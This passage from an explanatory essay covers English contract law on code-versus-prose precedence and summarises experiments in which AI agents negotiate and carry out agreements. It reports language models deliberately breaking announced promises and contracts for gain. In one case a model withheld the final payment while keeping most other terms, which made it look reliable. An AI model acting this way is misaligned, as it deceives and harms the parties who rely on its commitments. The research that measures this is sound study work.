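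Even under "the code prevails", English courts can rectify a document, which means correcting it when it fails to record what both sides had agreed. The company would need convincing evidence that both sides had intended "or" and had shown each other that they did. The chat log would be a good start. But if no person on either side had read the chat, the court would have to decide whose intention to look for, much as in *Quoine*. The company would have a better case than Quoine's customers in one respect, because it was mistaken about a term of the deal and not merely about how a system would behave. If the venue's staff had noticed the "and" and kept quiet, the company's case would be stronger still.

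If the parties haven't agreed whether the prose or the code takes precedence, the ordinary rules of interpretation apply, and Norton Rose Fulbright warns that a contract may be void if those rules can't make it certain. In this example, the company would have a good argument that the chat was the contract and the formula was only a way to carry it out. The guide to the UNCITRAL model law notes that code often only carries out a contract. But the venue could answer that the chat was only a negotiation and that the formula, which both sides accepted last, was the final contract. English courts generally don't use earlier negotiations to interpret a final contract, although they do consider them when asked to rectify it. Without a precedence clause, a $600 dispute could depend on which message counted as the acceptance.

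This is why the Law Commission advises parties to state which version prevails if a term appears in both the words and the code, and whether the code defines their obligations or only performs them (DLA Piper, 2022). It also advises them to allocate the risk of bugs, faulty data and mistaken beliefs about how the code will perform (Ashurst). The Commission suggests a plain-language term sheet as one aid to interpretation (Slaughter and May). A court could compare it with the code.

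A precedence clause settles which version binds, but it doesn't return money the program has already paid out. Suppose the error had gone the other way and the program had refunded every customer, including those who cancelled on Thursday and whose rooms stayed empty. If the words prevail, the venue can demand the money back, but it has to pursue each customer for $600. In practice, the party the code favours holds the money while the other decides whether a claim is worth the cost.

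When a language model has translated a deal into code, it is usually safer to agree that the words prevail, because the parties probably read the words and may not have been able to read the code. This matters most for consumers. British law requires a trader's written terms to be in plain and intelligible language, and if a term could have different meanings, the one most favourable to the consumer prevails. A court might not enforce a clause that gives precedence to code the consumer can't read.

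That choice makes the outcome less certain, because either side can reopen a monitor's verdict by arguing about the English, which is the kind of dispute the formula was meant to prevent. Letting the code prevail makes more sense for a table of fees that both sides have tested. One contract can also apply different rules to different terms. For example, the venue and the company could agree that the code determines the amount of a refund and the chat determines who is entitled to one.

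Agents that close a deal in a few messages are unlikely to negotiate such a clause each time. A marketplace could instead include it in the rules every owner accepts on joining, alongside the rule on who an agent's messages are attributed to.

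## Do agents keep their agreements better when the terms are checkable?

Courts and precedence clauses matter only after something has gone wrong, but checkable terms might also lead agents to break fewer agreements. Exact wording makes the parties less likely to misunderstand what they owe. A monitor makes it more likely that somebody notices a breach. Software can also enforce a term by moving the money itself or charging a penalty. Experiments with AI agents often change several of these at once, so working out which one made the difference takes some care.

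### Promises that nothing enforces

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on six classic games in which players announce a move and then choose one in private. In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, a group of people share a restaurant bill equally. A cheap dish costs $2 and is worth $5 to the person who eats it, while an expensive one costs $8 and is worth $10. With five diners, the payoffs are:

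```
all order cheap:       5 − 10/5 = 3.00 each
one orders expensive:  10 − 16/5 = 6.80 for that diner
                       5 − 16/5 = 1.80 for each of the others
all order expensive:   10 − 40/5 = 2.00 each
```

A diner who announces "cheap" and orders the expensive dish gains $3.80 if the others keep their word. The announcement is fully checkable because it names one of two possible actions. But a diner who breaks it faces no penalty beyond the effects on the game itself.

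The models broke their word in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, ranging from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. On average, they broke it 72.9 per cent of the time when they could gain without making the group worse off, and 38.4 per cent of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense.

These rates probably overstate how often the models would break promises they made themselves. The researchers wrote the announcements and told each model what it had announced, so that every model faced the same choices. They argue that a model that breaks a promise somebody else wrote would probably break its own too, but a model could also reasonably give less weight to words it didn't choose. The study didn't include games without announcements for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the announcements influenced the models. A player choosing at random would break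 its word half the time in a game with two actions and five times in six in a game with six actions.

When they broke from what they had announced, most of the models usually showed little sign in their reasoning of having noticed. This is weak evidence of what they took into account, because the instructions asked for only brief reasoning. If they did overlook what they had announced, a reminder might help even without a penalty.

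In a second experiment, the agents made their own announcements. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 play ten rounds of the same six games in groups of five. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its action. Every agent then saw what the others had announced and done, so all breaches were visible.

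| Model | Fewest broken announcements | Most broken announcements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, where the group's reward depends on its laziest member | 96.7%, in the Diner's Dilemma |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2%, where fishermen share a lake that overfishing destroys | 98.6%, where a bar is fun only if under half the group goes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, where the group's reward depends on its laziest member | 61.9%, where one player has to volunteer to bear a cost |

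GPT-5.2 broke at least 90 per cent of its announcements in every round of the Diner's Dilemma, even though the promises were exact and breaches were certain to be detected. Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round of that game and 6 per cent in the second, and its rate later settled between 12 and 28 per cent. In the games where the models broke their word most, their private plans had already described the breach more than 90 per cent of the time, so clearer wording would not have prevented those breaches.

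Agents can break fewer commitments without behaving any better. When Shi and colleagues put Claude and GPT-5.2 in the same group, both models began the Diner's Dilemma by announcing "cheap" and ordering the expensive dish. By the fourth round their announcements matched their orders, but only because they now announced "expensive". They still ordered the expensive dish and earned the same $2.00. Groups of Llama agents, by contrast, broke 98.4 per cent of their announcements, mostly by announcing "expensive" and ordering cheap, and earned almost the full $3.00 each.

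The announcements specified the action exactly, but not whether the agent was committed to it. Llama tended to treat the others' announcements as commitments, while Claude and GPT-5.2 did not. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of $0.02 a round, compared with $2.62 for each of the others. In Singh's terms, the group had no shared rule that an announcement creates a commitment, so a monitor could report that an agent had not done what it announced, but not that it had broken a commitment.

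### What a binding contract does in theory

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) had already shown that enforceable contracts can solve such problems for simpler agents, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward (reinforcement learning). Before they act, the agents can agree on a formal contract that moves reward between them depending on what they do. The transfers are part of the game, so an agent that has agreed to a contract can't withhold the reward it owes.

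The Diner's Dilemma shows why this works. Whatever the others order, switching from the cheap dish to the expensive one gains a diner the same amount:

```
(10 − 8/5) − (5 − 2/5) = 8.40 − 4.60 = 3.80
```

A contract that charges a diner $4 for ordering the expensive dish, and divides the money among the other diners, makes the cheap dish the better choice for everybody, so no diner has to trust another.

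Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the agents can see the full state of the game and have a rich enough set of contracts to choose from, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the best outcome for the group. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent could do better by changing its own strategy at any point in the game. The proof assumes fully rational agents. In practice, learning agents had difficulty with the contracts, and the researchers had to design a special training method to get good results.

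### A supply contract with exact terms

Agents that negotiate in English have to find suitable terms themselves, and often nobody outside the deal will enforce those terms. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, 2026) tested agents in this situation with ContractSim, a simulation of a supply contract. A customer with $200 negotiates with a caterer for regular deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup. The two then carry out the contract over eleven weeks, alternating between payments and deliveries. In the harder versions, ingredient prices change, food spoils and some orders arrive incomplete.

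Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played both roles in every combination. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. Gemini, acting as a parser, then translated each agreement into a fixed form:

```
prices          one for each of the 3 dishes
deliveries      3 quantities in each of 5 weeks
payments        6 amounts
contingencies   any of: substitution, deduction, rollover, termination
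```

The four contingencies cover what happens when a delivery falls short or a party breaks the contract. The caterer may replace some dishes with others of equal value, the customer may deduct the missing food from the next payment, the caterer may make up the shortfall in the next delivery, or the injured party may stop performing.

A manual check found that the parser had translated all 159 agreements correctly. The task was easy because the agents' instructions required them to state every price, quantity and payment as a whole number. The parser left any other kind of remedy out of the formal version, which also could not have represented a promise of "fresh, good-quality food". The result shows that a current model can reliably extract two dozen numbers and a few standard clauses from a negotiated text, which is much easier than formalizing whatever two agents write.

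Some of these exact contracts were hard to keep. Even if both sides did their best, the agreements averaged only a 90 per cent chance of running to the end without a breach. About 15 per cent left at least one party worse off than no deal. The agents rarely added contingencies unless the researchers told them to consider doing so, and the added clauses did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil. If half the tomatoes failed to arrive, a monitor would correctly report a breach even though the caterer had done nothing wrong.

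To study how models carry out contracts separately from how they negotiate them, Sajja and colleagues wrote 180 new contracts and gave them to fresh copies of the models, none of which had taken part in any negotiation. The other party was a program with a fixed strategy. They ran 4,860 games, some of them between two programs. The table shows the share of contracts that each model broke first when its partner was programmed to keep the contract as long as the model did.

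| Party | As customer | As caterer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 28.9% |
| Program that tries to comply | 0% | 2.8% |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment after all the food had arrived. It made about five in six payments as agreed, so a count of kept terms would make it look fairly reliable. On average, it ended up about $22 better off than the complying program.

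In the versions with random events, the models broke contracts about as often when the chance of fulfilling them was 95 per cent as when it was 55 per cent, so difficulty doesn't explain these breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94 per cent of the customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56 per cent of the caterers'. A caterer can run out of ingredients by mistake, but a customer who doesn't pay usually has the money and has decided not to.

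Both sides could see every missed payment and delivery, and every contract let the injured party stop performing after a breach. That right gives a caterer little protection against a customer who breaks the contract at the very end, because the caterer has nothing left to withhold. The models also broke contracts about as often with a partner program that stopped after a breach as with one that carried on. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90 per cent of cases with the first program and 87 per cent with the second. But the two programs behave identically until someone breaks the contract, so a model couldn't tell beforehand which one it faced. The comparison therefore doesn't show how a credible threat to stop performing would affect breaches.

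The prospect of further business could supply such a threat. Sajja and colleagues prove that a party does best to comply if both sides always notice a breach, stop dealing with each other afterwards, and care enough about future contracts:

```
comply if   δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

T  payoff from breaking the contract while the other side keeps it
R  payoff when both keep it
P  payoff when neither performs
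δ  value of the next contract relative to this one
```

GPT-5.6 Sol's average payoff as a customer was about 366. The complying program got 344, and a customer who does no business keeps its budget of 200. These figures put the threshold at 22/166, or about 0.13. A customer who valued the next contract at only a seventh of this one would still do better to make the last payment.

In the experiment, mentioning the future sharply cut the rate of first breaches, to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. One version added a sentence saying that the game was repeated and that the agent might lose later contracts with the same partner if it breached this one. Another told the agent to plan ahead and avoid breaking the contract unilaterally. With both additions, the customers' payoffs fell towards the complying program's, and the caterers' payoffs fell well below that level.

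The researchers originally instructed the models only to maximize their own payoff, so the high breach rates partly reflect those instructions. An operator can give different instructions, but the other party can't see them, and an operator who profits from breaches has a reason to leave the warning out. A supplier would be safer if the customer had to put the last payment in escrow before the final delivery, as the Airlock does with the travel agency's fee.

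### Compiled terms and terms read by a judge

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, enforced the terms and compared two ways of recording them. Their test, CT-Bench, is a game for two agents, Red and Blue, on a board of sixteen squares. Each agent has to cross from one corner to the opposite one, using up a chip of the matching colour for every square it enters. Red starts with red chips and Blue with blue ones, and each also gets two green chips for the corners. An agent that reaches its goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, up to 70 in all when both take a shortest path. An agent that doesn't reach its goal scores nothing.

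On some boards, each agent needs two chips from the other. In the main version of the game, they can't swap chips directly, so each promises to use its own chips for some of the other's moves. Either can refuse when the time comes, and an agent that has already crossed the squares it needed help with has no further reason to help its partner.

Before play begins, the agents may be able to negotiate a contract about particular squares. In the compiled version, a judge model summarizes the deal as JSON, a standard text format for structured data, and both agents have to accept the summary. Slightly simplified, two entries look like this:

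```
(2,0):  giver Red,   receiver Blue,  color red
(3,2):  giver Blue,  receiver Red,   color blue
```

Both versions enforce the terms, but they record them differently. In one, when Blue moves onto square (2,0), the software automatically takes a red chip from Red to pay for the move. If Red has none left, Red's score drops to zero. In the natural-language version, the agents agree in the chat and nobody writes a summary. The judge model reads the whole negotiation before each move, and if it decides that the contract covers the move, the software transfers the chip in the same way.

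On the boards where each agent needed the other, both agents finished in 79 per cent of games with compiled terms, 46 per cent with natural-language terms and 61 per cent with no contract. Enforcing loosely recorded terms was associated with worse results than relying on unenforced promises.

The judge's errors don't seem to explain this result. Wyse and colleagues found only three mistakes among the 1,155 moves it approved. They don't report how many moves it wrongly refused, but agents used about as many covered squares in both versions, so wrongful refusals were probably uncommon.

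The paper's explanation is that agents with a natural-language contract relied on it too much. The two agents needed a total of four chips from each other to finish. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, so the agents had to arrange the rest during play. They accepted an average of 1.4 further arrangements with compiled terms, which would roughly fill the gap, but only 0.7 with natural-language terms. Agents that declined to trade cited the existing contract as a reason 94 per cent of the time with natural-language terms and 74 per cent with compiled terms.

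Agents could plausibly keep their agreements better when the terms are checkable, since a short list makes it easier to see which squares the contract leaves out. In one published negotiation, Red offered a red chip for a blue square, and a later draft gave the wrong colour for the goal. The agents corrected both errors before they agreed. A transcript keeps the abandoned drafts, while a compiled contract contains only the final list.

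The compiled version also gave the agents a summary and made them confirm it, so the result doesn't show that JSON itself was responsible. A short summary in plain English might have helped just as much, but the researchers didn't test one. For most deals between agents, that would be an easier fix than a formal language.

The study is also limited to six models, all released in 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the researchers instructed them to be selfish. In the main results, each model played only against a copy of itself, and all but GPT-4.1 played each board once per type of contract. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1 five times per board, the share of natural-language games in which both agents finished changed by 10 percentage points. A 33-point gap across all six models is unlikely to be due to chance, but the scores for individual models are much less certain.

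### Which effect comes from what

The separate scores for three of the models help distinguish the effect of enforcement from that of exact terms. The table shows each model's average score per player when it played a copy of itself on the boards where both players needed help.

| Model | No contract | Natural-language terms, enforced | Compiled terms, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 | 39.1 | 65.0 |
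| GPT-4.1 | 60.9 | 46.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 5.8 | 42.5 | 50.0 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always kept its unenforced promises and reached the maximum score without a contract. Both kinds of contract made its result worse. Qwen3-30B broke 94 per cent of its unenforced promises across all the boards. Most of its improvement came when loose terms were enforced, and compiling those terms added less.

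Contracts also made a difference when the two agents were different models. When GPT-4.1 moved first and played Qwen without a contract, Qwen broke all 31 of its promises and GPT-4.1 scored nothing. With compiled terms, GPT-4.1 averaged 54 points. An agent that knows its partner is reliable may therefore do better with an informal deal, but agents seldom know this about a partner they haven't dealt with before.

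Enforcement helps only if it covers the promise an agent is tempted to break. In a third kind of contract, the agents agreed on how many points each would give the other for reaching the goal. These terms were also exact, and the software enforced them automatically. Qwen nearly always signed, but its average score rose only from 5.8 to 9.2. Under this contract, an agent earned points for helping its partner finish but could still refuse to pay for any particular move.

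The comparisons in these experiments therefore answer different questions:

| Comparison | What differs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| ContractSim, with and without a warning | The agent's instructions | How far instructions alone reduce breaches of exact terms |
| CT-Bench, compiled or natural-language terms | The record of the terms, and whether the agents confirm a summary | The effect of a clearer record when software enforces both |
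| CT-Bench, natural-language terms or no contract | Negotiation and automatic transfers | The combined effect of making a loose contract and enforcing it |
| CT-Bench, compiled terms or no contract | Negotiation, a clear record and automatic transfers | The effect of the whole package |

None of these experiments isolates the effect of detection. In ContractSim and the repeated games, every agent could see every breach, and neither experiment had a version in which breaches stayed hidden. Claude may have improved after the first round of the Diner's Dilemma because its announcements were public, or equally because it saw what everyone earned. In the Diplomacy experiments with formal contracts, agents that broke their word lost their advantage once others retaliated, so the effect of detection can't be separated from that of punishment.

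A better test would use one supply contract and change one thing at a time to show what each change adds. One group of agents would get the terms in ordinary English, with no monitor. A second group would get the same English with a monitor that reports breaches to both sides. A third would get an exact version of the terms with the same monitor, and a fourth would get all of that plus a deposit that a late customer loses. The researchers would also have to compare what the agents agreed to, because an agent that stands to lose a deposit may protect itself by promising less.
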